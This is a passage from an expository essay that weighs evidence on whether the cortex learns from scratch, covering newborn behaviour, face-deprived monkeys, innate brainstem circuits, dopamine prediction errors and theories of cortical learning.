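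This shows that the right hemisphere can learn to do a job that the left usually does, though the job may not be new to it. Martin, Seydell-Greenwald and colleagues (2022), in *A Weak Shadow of Early Life Language Processing*, scanned 39 children and 14 young adults and found that a weak version of the left hemisphere's pattern of language activity persists on the right in mature brains. Strokes on the right side around birth can also impair language. The right hemisphere's language areas also resemble those on the left in structure and connections, so language moving there is only weak evidence that dissimilar areas share a learning rule.

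Language is also unusually resilient. Most children who have a stroke around birth have lifelong problems with movement, thinking or other abilities, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that healthy cortex can take over almost any function. These problems are weaker evidence against a shared learning rule, because severe strokes often destroy the fibres beneath the cortex as well, and even a very general learner can't move a hand without a working connection to the spinal cord.

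A woman known as EG has been missing most of her left temporal lobe, probably since birth, but has normal language and thinking. Her language areas are in her right hemisphere. Tuckute, Paunov and colleagues (2022), in *Frontal language areas do not emerge in the absence of temporal language areas*, found that her left frontal lobe had not developed the language areas that most people have there. If genes had equipped that tissue for language, it might have become active anyway. It seems to have needed language areas in the left temporal lobe, which fits the view that an area's job depends heavily on the signals it receives. One case can't rule out that innate frontal circuits were present but lacked the input they needed.

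A later study of EG's cerebellum, *The cerebellum specializes for language even in the absence of contralateral neocortical inputs* (Wang, Tuckute and colleagues, 2026), complicates this picture. Each side of the cerebellum works mainly with the opposite side of the cortex, so EG's right cerebellum should have had no language signals from its usual source. It nevertheless had a region that responded to language but not to a demanding memory task. Wang and colleagues also examined a 14-year-old girl who was born without a left hemisphere but had no language or cognitive impairment. The layout of language responses in her right cerebellum correlated at 0.72 with the typical layout. They infer that some of the cerebellum's organisation doesn't depend on the cortex. Genes may specify where language goes in the cerebellum, but signals from the right hemisphere might also reach the right cerebellum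 by a less direct route and shape its language responses.

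## What newborns can do before they have learned

Blind adults and stroke patients have had years of experience, so we can learn little from their brains about what the cortex contained at the start. Newborns are a better test of learning from scratch. If the cortex's outputs are useless until it has learned something, then any useful behaviour at birth must come from another part of the brain, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, or the cortex must have learned it in the womb. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, Byrnes compares the whole cortex to a memory system, which helps an animal only once it has stored some memories.

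### Tongue imitation and three checks

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether newborns can imitate. If an adult sticks his tongue out at a newborn, she sometimes sticks out hers. To do this by imitation, she would have to match something she sees to a part of her body that she can only feel. Some laboratories find evidence of imitation and others don't. Newborns may stick out their tongues at anything interesting, since flashing lights and bursts of music have the same effect. They also do it spontaneously, and more often at birth than in the following three months, according to *Protracted development of motor cortex constrains rich interpretations of infant cognition* (Blumberg and Adolph, 2023). Byrnes found two widely respected books on child development that present newborn imitation as a solid fact.

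He suggests three checks for any claim about what young infants can do:

1. *Is the behaviour real?* The experiment may be unreliable, or it may have a duller explanation.
2. *Did the infant learn it?* A three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds to learn from, and even a baby born today could have learned something in the womb.
3. *Which part of the brain produces it?* Learning from scratch rules out unlearned useful behaviour from the cortex, but allows it from the brainstem.

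Researchers put newborns face down on a small skateboard and found that babies with French mothers moved their limbs more when they heard French than when they heard English. The researchers concluded that newborns have cortical networks ready to recognise their native language. But they couldn't reproduce the effect in babies with English-speaking mothers. The babies could also have become familiar with French in the womb, and the response may not depend on the cortex, because the brainstem also processes speech sounds.

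The third check also undermines an older argument that newborns use their visual cortex. In the 1980s, researchers showed newborns slanted bars until the babies lost interest, then tilted the bars the other way, and the babies started looking again. Some researchers took this as proof, because they thought only the cortex had neurons that respond to particular angles. Researchers have since found such neurons in the superior colliculus and even in the retina.

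### Who controls a newborn's movements

Blumberg and Adolph go further and argue that the human cortex doesn't control any movement at birth. Their best evidence comes from electrical stimulation of the primary motor cortex (M1) in young animals. In rats, stimulation first produces movement about 25 days after birth, and at that age it produces only simple movements such as extending the wrist. In kittens less than 60 days old, it produces movement at only 5 percent of the sites tested, compared with about 67 percent at nearly three months. Axons from a rat's M1 reach the neurons that drive its muscles within days of birth, so the wiring is in place about three weeks before stimulating M1 produces movement.

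M1 is active during this time, but as a sensory area. In 20-day-old rats, its neurons fire after a limb moves, not before. Brain scanners are too slow to show that order, so researchers with only scans could easily have concluded that M1 was causing the movement. The brainstem can produce movement earlier. Stimulating the superior colliculus of a two-day-old kitten moves its eyes, limbs, neck, whiskers and ears.

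The human evidence is less direct. A stroke in the cortex often paralyses an adult at once, but babies who have a similar stroke around birth show no detectable movement problem at first. The disability usually appears at least six months later. Blumberg and Adolph originally estimated that cortical control begins at 3 to 6 months. When critics objected that they had relied on rodents, they added data from macaques and compared the developmental timetables of four species. In *Infant action and cognition* (2023), they concluded that M1 is unlikely to influence human movement before six months.

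However, they describe one kind of human evidence inconsistently. In their first article, they say that magnetic pulses over a newborn's M1 produce movements, but in their later reply, they say that the pulses produce electrical activity in the arm muscles without movement. They also admit that they found no studies in any species that used cortical stimulation to find out when the cortex starts to control the eyes. This is a serious gap, because most research on what young infants know relies on where they look. Liu, Raz and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence for discontinuity between infants and adults*, propose that the cortex influences eye movements weakly from the start and more strongly over the first year, which the existing data can't rule out.

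Even if Blumberg and Adolph are right that the cortex begins controlling movement late, it could still contain innate knowledge. Suppose a newborn's cortex had an innate face detector that couldn't affect behaviour until its outgoing connections matured. All useful newborn behaviour would still come from outside the cortex, as Byrnes predicts, but the claim that the cortex learns from scratch would be false, because the detector would become useful by maturing rather than by learning. To distinguish such a cortex from one that learns from scratch, researchers have to find out what the young cortex responds to and whether those responses depend on the animal's experience.

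### A brainstem that looks for faces

The most studied case is faces, since newborns tend to look at face-like patterns. In 1991 the psychologists John Morton and Mark Johnson proposed that a subcortical mechanism turns newborns towards faces, and that the cortex learns to recognise faces from the many examples this provides. If they are right, the newborns' preference is not evidence that the cortex contains an innate idea of a face.

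If they are right, the newborn preference is an example of hardwired steering. The subcortical mechanism needs little information about faces, because a crude preference for certain patterns would be enough to give the cortex good examples. Some researchers think newborns respond only to simple visual features that faces happen to have. Either explanation is compatible with a cortex that learns from scratch.

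### Scans of newborns and young infants

The newborn cortex already has some organization. Arcaro and Livingstone (2017), in *A hierarchical, retinotopic proto-organization of the primate visual system at birth*, scanned two macaques aged 10 and 18 days. Video clips produced almost no detectable response in the cortex, apart from a weak one in part of V1. But when the monkeys were at rest, activity in each of 16 visual areas correlated most strongly with activity in the matching area of the other hemisphere. These patterns also followed maps of visual space. The monkeys showed no selectivity for faces until months later.

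Humans seem similar. *Development of visual cortex in human neonates is selectively modified* reports scans of 73 babies within a day of birth. Matching visual areas in the two hemispheres were already linked more strongly than neighbouring areas. The division into areas therefore doesn't require visual experience, which fits Byrnes's assumption that genes specify the large-scale wiring.

Responses to particular kinds of object are harder for him to explain. Kosakowski, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy*, collected usable scans from 65 infants who watched videos of faces, bodies, objects and scenes. In the 33 infants with enough data to examine individual regions, the fusiform face area and two other regions responded most to faces, even in the youngest group, aged two to five months. *The emergence of visual category representations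 in infants' brains*, which recorded electrical activity from the scalp, found face responses only after four months of age.

In *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, Arcaro and Livingstone argue that early responses like these may not be specific to faces. Young macaques respond more to videos of faces than of scenes, but don't distinguish faces from objects until later. Faces are curved and their movement is concentrated in one place, so a region that responds more to these features would seem to prefer faces. This explanation is less convincing for Kosakowski and colleagues' infants, who responded more to faces than to moving toys, though the videos could still have differed in simple visual features.

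Infants also distinguish other categories early. In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) showed 101 two-month-olds pictures from 12 categories, such as cats, trees and shopping carts. In visual areas on the underside of the brain, two pictures from the same category produced more similar activity than two from different categories, even after the researchers allowed for size, colour and simple measures of shape. The match between this activity and a division into animate and inanimate things rose from 0.20 at two months to 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults.

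The researchers leave open whether two months of looking is enough to learn these categories. They suspect that some of the ability is innate, because young babies see poorly. But the infants' brain activity matched that of an artificial neural network trained on images more closely than that of an untrained network with the same design. This shows that a system can learn such categories from images, but not that the babies did. Scans at two months can't settle whether the ability is innate or learned, because the babies have already had time to learn.

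### Monkeys raised without seeing a face

A stronger test is to control what an animal sees. In *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) raised three macaques from birth without letting them see faces. Their caretakers wore welders' masks, but played with them several times a day and gave them toys and moving, fur-covered surrogates. The monkeys could hear and smell other macaques behind a curtain.

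By 200 days of age, four normally raised macaques had stable face patches, which are regions that respond more to faces than to other objects. The three face-deprived monkeys had weak, inconsistent or no face patches, but they had regions for hands, bodies and scenes in roughly the usual places. Their maps of visual space were also normal. When shown photographs containing both faces and hands, they looked more at the hands, while the normally raised monkeys looked more at the faces.

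The experiment therefore removed one category from the monkeys' experience, and that was the only category for which they failed to develop normal regions, as one would expect if the regions form through learning. Arcaro and colleagues also explain why face patches usually form in the same places. Monkeys look directly at faces, so faces mostly activate the part of the innate map that represents the centre of vision, and the cortex there becomes specialised for them. This can't be the whole explanation, since people born blind also have regions that respond to faces.

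One objection is that the monkeys had an innate face region that deteriorated from disuse. Arcaro and colleagues reply that nobody has found face patches in newborns. *Development of the macaque face-patch system* reports that in normally raised macaques, scanned from as early as 10 days old, face patches emerged only over the first five or six months. The reply is good but not conclusive, because scans can miss small groups of cells, and researchers have recorded face-selective neurons in macaques less than six weeks old.

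The experiment reveals less about the newborn preference for faces. To avoid exposing the deprived monkeys to faces too early, the researchers didn't test where the monkeys looked until they were 90 days old, and an early subcortical preference could have faded by then. Results from other deprivation experiments are disputed. *Face processing in animal models* cites Japanese macaques that still preferred faces after months without seeing any as evidence of an innate response, but Arcaro and colleagues point out that the preference wasn't statistically significant in those animals. Morton and Johnson's theory is compatible with either reading, because under it the brainstem directs gaze toward faces while the cortex still has to learn what they look like.

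### Retinal waves as training data

Learning can also start before an animal sees anything. As the visual system develops, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina, so neighbouring cells tend to fire together. The learning rule that may have built the visual map in rewired ferrets could therefore operate before the eyes open. Byrnes suggests that the waves could serve as fake sensory data for a learning algorithm. Arcaro and Livingstone think that chemical gradients create rough maps first, and that the waves then refine them. Visual neurons develop abnormal responses in mice with a mutation that makes the waves less orderly.

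The body may train the brain in a similar way. In rodent embryos, the spinal cord produces the first movements without outside stimulus, and *More Than a Small Brain* describes how the resulting sensations strengthen the first circuits that link sensation and movement. After birth, the brainstem of a sleeping eight-day-old rat produces hundreds of thousands of twitches a day. Each twitch sends a signal from the limb or whisker back to the cortex, including M1. Blumberg and Adolph think the resulting sensory map of the body is the basis for M1's later control of movement.

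These processes make it harder to separate innate abilities from learned ones. If genes produce the waves and the waves train V1, an animal could have working edge detectors when it first opens its eyes. Like the song of Byrnes's imagined bird, the detectors would be innate in one sense, but a learning rule would still have built them.

Ringach (2007), in *On the Origin of the Functional Architecture of the Cortex*, proposes that the maps in V1 could arise from the arrangement of cells in the retina and a simple rule for connecting them to the cortex. Orderly responses at birth therefore don't show that the cortex has learned them.

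### How much can be innate

Learning from scratch allows a lot of innate structure. The table shows where the limit falls for four features of young animals.

| Feature | Compatible with learning from scratch if | Incompatible if |
|---|---|---|
| Areas and maps of visual space at birth | They guide later learning | They let the cortex produce useful behaviour before any learning |
| Cells in V1 that detect edges at first sight | Spontaneous activity trained them | They form without such training and the animal can use them at once |
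| Newborns' preference for faces | The brainstem produces it | An untrained cortex produces it |
| Cortical regions for faces | They need experience to become useful | They mature into working face detectors without it |

If supporters of the hypothesis can explain anything found at birth as learning in the womb, evidence from newborns cannot test it. They therefore have to say what the cortex could have learned from spontaneous activity. It could plausibly learn from retinal waves which points are neighbours, and perhaps how edges move, but it is hard to see how it could learn what a face looks like. Face recognition at birth would therefore be strong evidence against learning from scratch, but edge detection would not.

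Evolution could have produced much more elaborate spontaneous activity, with patterns that resemble faces or predators. The cortex would then still learn from scratch by Byrnes's definition, but the genes would supply detailed knowledge as training data. The hypothesis would be true but would hardly differ in practice from the idea that evolution has pretrained the cortex.

Researchers could test whether a particular circuit is learned from spontaneous activity by disrupting that activity without otherwise changing how the brain develops. If the circuit still formed and was useful the first time the animal needed it, it would not have been learned from that activity. One such circuit wouldn't refute Byrnes's broader view, since he expects minor exceptions, but innate detectors for many kinds of object across the cortex would. The face-deprived monkeys are evidence against an innate face detector,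 the one many researchers most expected to find. Nobody has done the equivalent experiment for the categories that two-month-olds distinguish.

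## Experiments on innate reward and reflex circuits

Byrnes thinks the hypothalamus and brainstem produce an animal's first useful behaviour and also steer what its cortex learns. Neuroscientists can test this in animals by switching particular groups of cells on and off. The results mostly concern hardwired steering and provide almost no evidence on whether cortical areas share a learning rule.

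### What the steering circuits contain

In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes compares the innate circuits to "business logic", programmers' term for code that meets specific practical requirements, such as attaching a certain form to every Californian tax return. An animal's version would be a long list of rules, such as getting goosebumps when cold. Under another rule, an animal short of food would feel hungry, start rewarding its cortex for finding food, and become less fertile and less sensitive to pain. This food rule combines direct control of the body with steering of the cortex.

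These rules can only refer to things that innate circuits can detect. The brainstem can detect a bitter taste, but not debt or popularity. It therefore needs its own sensory processing. For taste, this happens in a nucleus in the medulla, separate from the taste cortex. The neuroscientist David Linden considers such duplication clumsy design, but Byrnes thinks it is necessary because evolution can't attach a reflex to neurons that learn from scratch. If Byrnes is right, an animal should keep its innate reactions to things it sees when its visual cortex stops working.

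### Escape from an expanding dark shape

Yilmaz and Meister (2013), in *Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli*, described a reaction that suits this test. They put mice in a box with a screen for a ceiling and an opaque nest in one corner. A black disc appeared overhead and grew ten times as wide in a quarter of a second, like an approaching hawk. Most of the mice ran to the nest and the others froze. Three of the ten started running before the disc stopped growing. Mice react this way the first time they see the disc.

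The reaction depends on the disc's brightness, growth and position. No mouse fled within a second from a white disc that grew or shrank, or from a disc that darkened without growing. A dark disc that grew beneath the floor caused no escapes. For discs above the floor, *Visual spatial location influences selection of instinctive behaviours in mouse* reports escapes on 75 percent of trials when the disc was overhead and 53 percent when it was to the side.

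The escape begins in the superior colliculus. In *Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and freezing responses to looming stimuli*, Shang, Chen and colleagues (2018) studied a type of cell there that responds most strongly to objects on a collision course with the eye. Two groups of these cells send signals along separate routes. Activating one route made mice run and then freeze, while activating the other made them freeze. Blocking the cells' output made the mice run more slowly and freeze less fully, but they still reacted, so other cells must contribute.

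Whether a mouse runs also depends on the periaqueductal gray, a brainstem region that receives signals from the colliculus. Stempel, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Tonically active GABAergic neurons in the dorsal periaqueductal gray control instinctive escape*, found that inhibitory neurons there fire constantly and restrain the cells that start an escape. They made these neurons sensitive to light and controlled them through an optical fibre. Activating the neurons as a threat appeared reduced the chance of escape from 88 to 13 percent. Silencing them during a faint threat raised it from 28 to 78 percent, so the neurons help set the threshold for running.

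This threshold seems to have evolved to differ between species. *The neural basis of species-specific defensive behaviour in Peromyscus mice* (Baier, Reinhard et al., 2025) compared two closely related species of deer mice. The species that lives in dense vegetation mostly flees from an expanding disc, while the one that lives in open fields briefly freezes. When the researchers inhibited neurons in the periaqueductal gray of the dense-vegetation species, it started to escape as late as the open-field species. They concluded that the difference arises in this region and not in the senses.

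Mice can react to the disc without the visual cortex. Mederos, Blakely and colleagues (2025), in *Overwriting an instinct*, silenced higher visual areas in mice that had never seen the disc, and the mice escaped as usual. *A non-image-forming visual circuit mediates the innate fear of heights* reports that untrained mice don't need their primary visual cortex to fear heights. Both results fit Byrnes's explanation of why the brain processes vision twice. They don't show that the visual cortex learns from scratch, since it could contain innate circuits for other purposes.

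The circuits that produce escape reflexes also send signals to parts of the brain that learn. Those signals, rather than the reflex itself, could serve as steering signals. The superior colliculus connects to the ventral tegmental area, which contains many of the brain's dopamine neurons. Kim, Kong and colleagues (2024) found in foraging rats that the periaqueductal gray can activate the amygdala's responses to predators.

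### Reward prediction error

Dopamine is the best-studied steering signal. The standard theory is that dopamine neurons signal a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward that arrives and the reward that was expected. The usual formula is:

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(state)

Here δ is the error and r is the current reward. V(state) is the future reward the animal has learned to expect in that state. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. After each step, the learner moves V(state) a little in the direction of the error.

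Suppose a tone comes at unpredictable times and juice worth 10 units always follows. At first the animal expects nothing, so the juice produces an error of 10. If the animal corrects half of each error, the tone's value rises to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75, and approaches 10. With γ = 0.9, the errors are as follows.

| Event | r | γV(next state) | V(state) | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first juice | 10 | 0 | 0 | +10 |
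| The tone, after learning | 0 | 9 | 0 | +9 |
| Juice that the animal expected | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| No juice when the animal expected it | 0 | 0 | 10 | −10 |

Recordings from dopamine neurons fit this pattern. *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement* (Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier work in which these neurons fired more after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicts reward, and less when an expected reward failed to arrive.

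Learning changes V in this formula but not r. The tone becomes valuable only because it predicts juice, and something other than this learning process must make juice rewarding. Byrnes attributes this to innate drives. The recordings are consistent with his view, but they show how the brain uses a reward, not what makes something rewarding.

### How finches evaluate their own songs

Rewards can come from inside the body. Young male zebra finches, for example, learn to sing by practising for weeks, without receiving food for singing correctly.

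*Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds* (Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues, 2016) tested whether dopamine neurons respond to how well a bird sings. While 26 finches sang, a computer played a short burst of sound over one chosen syllable in a little under half of the songs, so that the bird seemed to have made a mistake. Of 125 neurons recorded in the ventral tegmental area, 17 responded to these errors. Their firing fell by an average of 75 percent after a distorted syllable. When the syllable was not distorted, their firing rose by 77 percent at the moment the distortion would have come.

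The increase depended on how often the bird had heard the syllable distorted. In some birds, the researchers distorted one syllable half of the time and another a fifth of the time. A clean version raised firing by 67 percent for the first syllable but only 22 percent for the second. A prediction error should behave this way, since a clean syllable is a bigger surprise if the bird often hears it distorted. When the researchers played recordings to birds that weren't singing, the neurons' firing didn't differ between distorted and clean songs. The distorted sound therefore counted as an error only when the bird was singing, and wasn't unpleasant in itself.

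Those birds were adults that already knew their songs. Kasdin and colleagues measured dopamine in six young finches that were still learning theirs. They ranked each attempt at a syllable by how much closer it was to the bird's adult version than its recent attempts had been. Dopamine rose after the best tenth of attempts for 24 of 25 syllables and fell after the worst tenth for all 25. Later attempts also tended to shift towards the sounds that had been followed by more dopamine. This is only a correlation, but researchers had already shown in adult finches that activating the dopamine fibres after high-pitched versions of a syllable made the birds sing it higher.

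The finches complicate the idea of hardwired steering because they learn much of the standard they use to judge their songs. Unlike Byrnes's imagined bird, a real zebra finch first memorises an adult's song, and the signal that evaluates its singing probably depends on that memory. Mandelblat-Cerf, Las and colleagues (2014), in *A role for descending auditory cortical projections in songbird vocal learning*, found an area in the bird's pallium that receives signals from auditory areas and projects to the dopamine neurons. Damage to this area impairs song learning. *Correctness is its own reward* describes the general problem that a learner without outside rewards has to build an internal measure of success. The innate part could be little more than a rule that rewards the bird for matching the memorised song.

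But the memory isn't equally open to every song. *Mind the gap* (Araki, Bandi and Yazaki-Sugiyama, 2016) reports that zebra finches raised by Bengalese finches learned their foster parents' syllables but sang them with the silent gaps of zebra finch song. Some neurons in the young birds' auditory cortex already responded selectively to those gaps. This may be a counterexample to learning from scratch, because the selectivity is in the pallium and seems innate. But the selectivity could instead come from innate circuits lower in the auditory pathway.

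### Salt and the state of the body

Robinson and Berridge tested whether the value of a cue depends only on what an animal has experienced. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013), they describe an experiment with 12 rats:

1. A metal lever slid out of the wall and a tube then delivered water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A second lever came before sugar water, and a third predicted nothing.
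2. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever, some pressing themselves against the opposite wall. They approached and nibbled the sugar lever.
3. One night, the researchers injected drugs that mimic a severe lack of salt, a state the rats had never been in.
4. The next day, they presented the levers without any liquid.

The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared after the injections, then sniffed and gnawed it. They hadn't yet tasted the salty water again, so they had only known it as disgusting. Their interest in the sugar lever didn't increase, and they continued to ignore the third lever. When the researchers later gave them the salty water, they mostly showed signs of pleasure. After their salt levels recovered, they lost much of their interest in the salt lever.

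The formula for reward prediction error can't explain this by itself, because the rats had learned a negative value, V, for the lever, and V changes only when an animal experiences a new outcome. Robinson and Berridge therefore account for the body's current state by adding the logarithm of a factor, κ, to the learned value. In the state in which the animal learned, κ equals 1, so its logarithm is zero and the value stays the same. If the lever's learned value is −2 and salt hunger raises log κ to 5, the lever's value immediately becomes +3.

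κ can't be a general boost, because that would have made the sugar lever more attractive too. The rats must have remembered that the other lever meant saltiness, not just that it meant something bad. Their learned memory predicted a sensation, and a circuit sensitive to the body's need for salt determined that sensation's value. This is probably the most important result here for hardwired steering, because it suggests that the innate signals depend on the state of the body and can apply to something the animal has only predicted.

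The result may be limited to certain kinds of behaviour. In other experiments, rats had previously earned salt by performing an action, but when they were later deprived of salt, they did not perform the action until they had tasted salt in that state. Robinson and Berridge think the transformation requires a distinctive cue, such as the lever, for the rat to approach. They also acknowledge that training with the sugar lever may have made it easier for rats to find levers attractive.

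Researchers disagree about dopamine's role here. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* keeps the standard learning theory but makes reward depend on how far the body is from its healthy state. That explains why salt becomes rewarding, but explaining why the lever became attractive before the rats had tasted salt again takes a further step. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, argued that dopamine makes rewards "wanted" and is not responsible for learning about them. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* found that dopamine neurons respond to salt according to the body's need for it. Yet blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum, had no effect on appetite for salt. The evidence that innate circuits change what an animal seeks is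 therefore stronger than the evidence for any one account of dopamine.

### Hunger, aggression and company

Hunger depends partly on AgRP neurons, a small group of cells in the hypothalamus that become active when an animal is short of food. In 2011 Aponte, Atasoy and Sternson activated these cells in well-fed mice, which began eating within minutes without any training. Mice also learn to avoid places where researchers activate the cells. The cells become less active when a hungry mouse detects food, before it has eaten any, so the mouse, like the salt-deprived rats, responds to a prediction about food.

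The hypothalamus also contains circuits for social behaviour. In 2011, Lin and colleagues activated cells in its ventromedial part, which made male mice attack females and even an inflated glove. The innate circuit can evidently start an attack without a suitable opponent, though other signals normally help determine the target.

The need for company seems to work somewhat like hunger. Liu, Dulac and colleagues reported in 2025 that one group of cells in the mouse hypothalamus becomes active when a mouse is alone and another when it rejoins other mice. The first group promotes seeking company and the second produces something like satisfaction. Mice had to touch each other to satisfy the need. Touch is a simple signal that usually means a companion is present, so an innate circuit that uses it doesn't have to contain the concept of a companion. It is much less clear how such a signal could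 lead to human friendship.

### Animals without a cortex

If innate circuits can produce behaviour by themselves, some behaviour should survive the loss of the cortex. *Brain sites involved in endogenous analgesia* (2026) reviews evidence that animals can fight or flee without signals from above the brainstem. In early experiments, cats without a cortex could still show behaviour resembling rage, but they needed the hypothalamus to do so.

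Some social behaviour survives too. Jaak Panksepp and colleagues reported in 1994 that rats whose cortex they had removed soon after birth still invited each other to play as juveniles, although they pinned each other down less often. The drive to play therefore doesn't require a cortex, which supports Byrnes's view that social instincts originate outside it. But removing the cortex can't show what it normally contributes, which might include an innate circuit that refines play.

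### Whether innate circuits also learn

One objection to Byrnes's division is that the hypothalamus and brainstem change with experience. He answers that these circuits adjust only a few preset quantities, as with the mice that keep winning fights. *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* gives another example, the superior colliculus, which keeps its maps of sight, sound and eye movements aligned and can correct them in animals wearing prism glasses. Byrnes guesses that this takes about eight adjustable numbers, though he says he doesn't know the details. He also suggests asking whether a circuit would learn better if it were bigger. A bigger cortex probably would, but the question makes little sense for a circuit that counts won fights.

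The escape reflex is a harder case. Mederos and colleagues taught mice that the expanding disc was harmless by blocking their way to the shelter and showing them the disc at increasing contrast. The mice rarely fled from it afterwards. Silencing higher visual cortex during training prevented this learning, but silencing it after training made no difference. By then, the learned response was stored below the cortex, in an inhibitory region called the ventrolateral geniculate nucleus. When the researchers silenced this region, trained mice started fleeing again.

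In this experiment the cortex trained an innate circuit, which is the reverse of steering. Byrnes could reply that training changed only how strongly the region inhibits escape. *Flexible inhibitory control of visually evoked defensive behavior* supports this reading, since silencing the same region in other mice raised their chance of fleeing a faint disc from 37 to 82 percent. He would find it harder to explain a region that could store many separate lessons, such as that the disc is harmless in one room but dangerous in another.

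Learned fear can also look like innate fear. *Extinction and subsequent updating of innate fear responses* (2025) reports that repeatedly showing mice a harmless disc weakened both their reactions and the responses in the superior colliculus and periaqueductal gray. When the researchers paired the disc with a shock, the mice became afraid again, but the responses in those two regions didn't recover. Unlike the innate fear, the learned fear required a group of cells in the hippocampus.

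The cortex also influences innate circuits from moment to moment. *Genetic activation of ERK2 recapitulates core neurodevelopmental features of Rasopathy syndromes* lists visual, prefrontal and retrosplenial cortex among the areas that send signals to the superior colliculus and regulate escape. This influence is compatible with hardwired steering as long as the innate circuit still determines which sights count as threats. Zhao, Liu and Cang (2014) found evidence for this in awake mice, where visual cortex changed the size of the colliculus's responses to an expanding shape but not which shapes it responded to.

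### The comparison with the triune brain

Byrnes's division can sound like the triune brain theory, although he rejects its account of evolution. Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan popularised the theory, which divides the brain into a "lizard brain", a limbic system for emotion and a neocortex for reason.

MacLean's limbic system combined the hippocampus and amygdala with the hypothalamus. Byrnes instead groups the hippocampus and much of the amygdala with the cortex, because he thinks they learn from scratch. He doesn't think the hypothalamus does, so he groups it with the brainstem. He also thinks the striatum learns from scratch, so he moves it from the lizard brain to the learning subsystem. Hawkins also divides the brain in two and still uses the terms "old brain" and "new brain", but Byrnes thinks the two-part division works better without them.

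Even with this grouping, the brain may not divide cleanly in two. Byrnes says the thalamus doesn't learn entirely from scratch, even though one of its main jobs is to take part in the cortex's learning. His account could still hold with a few small exceptions, but not if the hypothalamus stores large amounts of learned content or the cortex contains many ready-made reflexes.

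## Theories, computer models and arguments from the size of the genome

If the whole cortex runs one learning algorithm, someone should eventually be able to write it down. Experiments on rewired ferrets and surveys of cell types can make a shared algorithm seem more or less likely, but they don't show what it computes. Three well-known proposals for the algorithm differ on what a patch of cortex does.

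### Columns that model whole objects

In most theories of vision, V1 detects edges, and only areas several steps further on recognise whole objects. Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay (2025), in *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0*, argue instead that every column, even in V1, learns models of complete objects by combining what it senses with how its sensor is moving.

Suppose a fingertip explores a mug. In the column that receives its signals, cells in layer 4 respond to the feature under the finger, such as a curved edge, and cells in layer 6 represent the finger's location on the mug. The column links each feature to its location. Cells in layer 3 stay active as long as the finger is on the mug, so they represent the mug itself. The learning rule is Hebbian, so it strengthens connections between cells that are active together. The same rule links layer 3 cells in different columns, so several fingers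 touching the mug at once can identify it faster than one finger could.

The location cells are the boldest part of the theory. Hawkins, Lewis and colleagues (2019), in *A Framework for Intelligence and Cortical Function Based on Grid Cells*, proposed that they resemble grid cells, which track an animal's position in its surroundings. According to the earlier *A Theory of How Columns in the Neocortex Enable Learning the Structure*, nobody knew how the cortex generates the location signal. In the newer version, signals about movement arrive through the thalamus, which rotates them to match the object's orientation. As evidence, Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of monkeys in a tilting chair, in which some V1 cells responded to an edge in the same way however the animal was tilted. This suggests that the brain corrects for tilt early, but not that V1 contains models of objects.

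Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, tested the idea with software called Monty, which moves a simulated eye or finger over household objects and senses only a small patch at a time. At each step it stores a location on the object, the orientation of the surface there, and features such as colour. To recognise an object, it makes many guesses about what the object is and how it is turned, and scores each guess by how well it predicts the next patch. In most of the experiments, Monty learned each object from 14 angles and could recognise it from new angles.

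During training, however, the researchers told Monty which object it was examining and how it was turned. An infant's cortex gets no such labels. Monty also uses ordinary coordinates and doesn't simulate neurons, so its success shows that the idea can work but not that columns use it. The theory omits the cortex's connections to the striatum, and Leadholm and colleagues leave learning from reward to future work. Hawkins thinks columns represent abstract ideas such as mathematics in the same way, but tests on household objects can't show this.

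### Learning from wrong predictions

In the other two proposals, the cortex learns by correcting its predictions. Predictive coding is the older one, and its best-known version is a 1999 model of the visual cortex by Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard. Each area sends the area below it a prediction of that area's activity. Some cells hold an area's best guess about the input, while others send the error, the difference between the prediction and the actual activity, up to the next area.

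Suppose a cell's activity is 1.0 and the area above predicted 0.6. An error cell signals 0.4, and the connection behind the prediction then changes by this rule:

change = learning rate × error × activity of the predicting cell

With a learning rate of 0.1 and an activity of 0.5, the connection grows by 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.02.

After Rao and Ballard trained their model on natural images, some of its error cells responded much less to a long bar than to a short one, as many real V1 cells do. Long edges are common in natural images, so the model predicts them with little error.

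It is less clear that the cortex has separate error cells. O'Reilly (2026), in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, argues that there is no significant evidence for the strict separation of pathways that predictive coding requires. He also objects that the standard version sends only errors upwards, although higher areas clearly represent the stimulus itself. This objection seems too strong, because each area in Rao and Ballard's model also has cells that represent an estimate of the stimulus. Predictive coding in this basic form also leaves out motivation, since predicting input does not by itself make a network seek food rather than stones.

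In O'Reilly's own theory, the same cells hold the prediction first and the outcome a moment later, and each connection responds to the change, so no cell has to signal the error. In the example above, the cell's activity would go from 0.6 to 1.0, and the rise of 0.4 would be the error. He calls this learning from a temporal derivative, a rate of change over time.

He thinks the thalamus produces this sequence about five times a second. Many fairly weak inputs from layer 6 of the cortex create a prediction there. Then a few very strong inputs from layer 5 of a lower area fire in a burst and replace the prediction with what actually happened. The thalamus sends both states back to the cortex. Because cortical areas excite each other, the change spreads, and each connection receives roughly the correction that backpropagation would give it. Backpropagation, the standard method for training artificial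 neural networks, works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts the connection accordingly.

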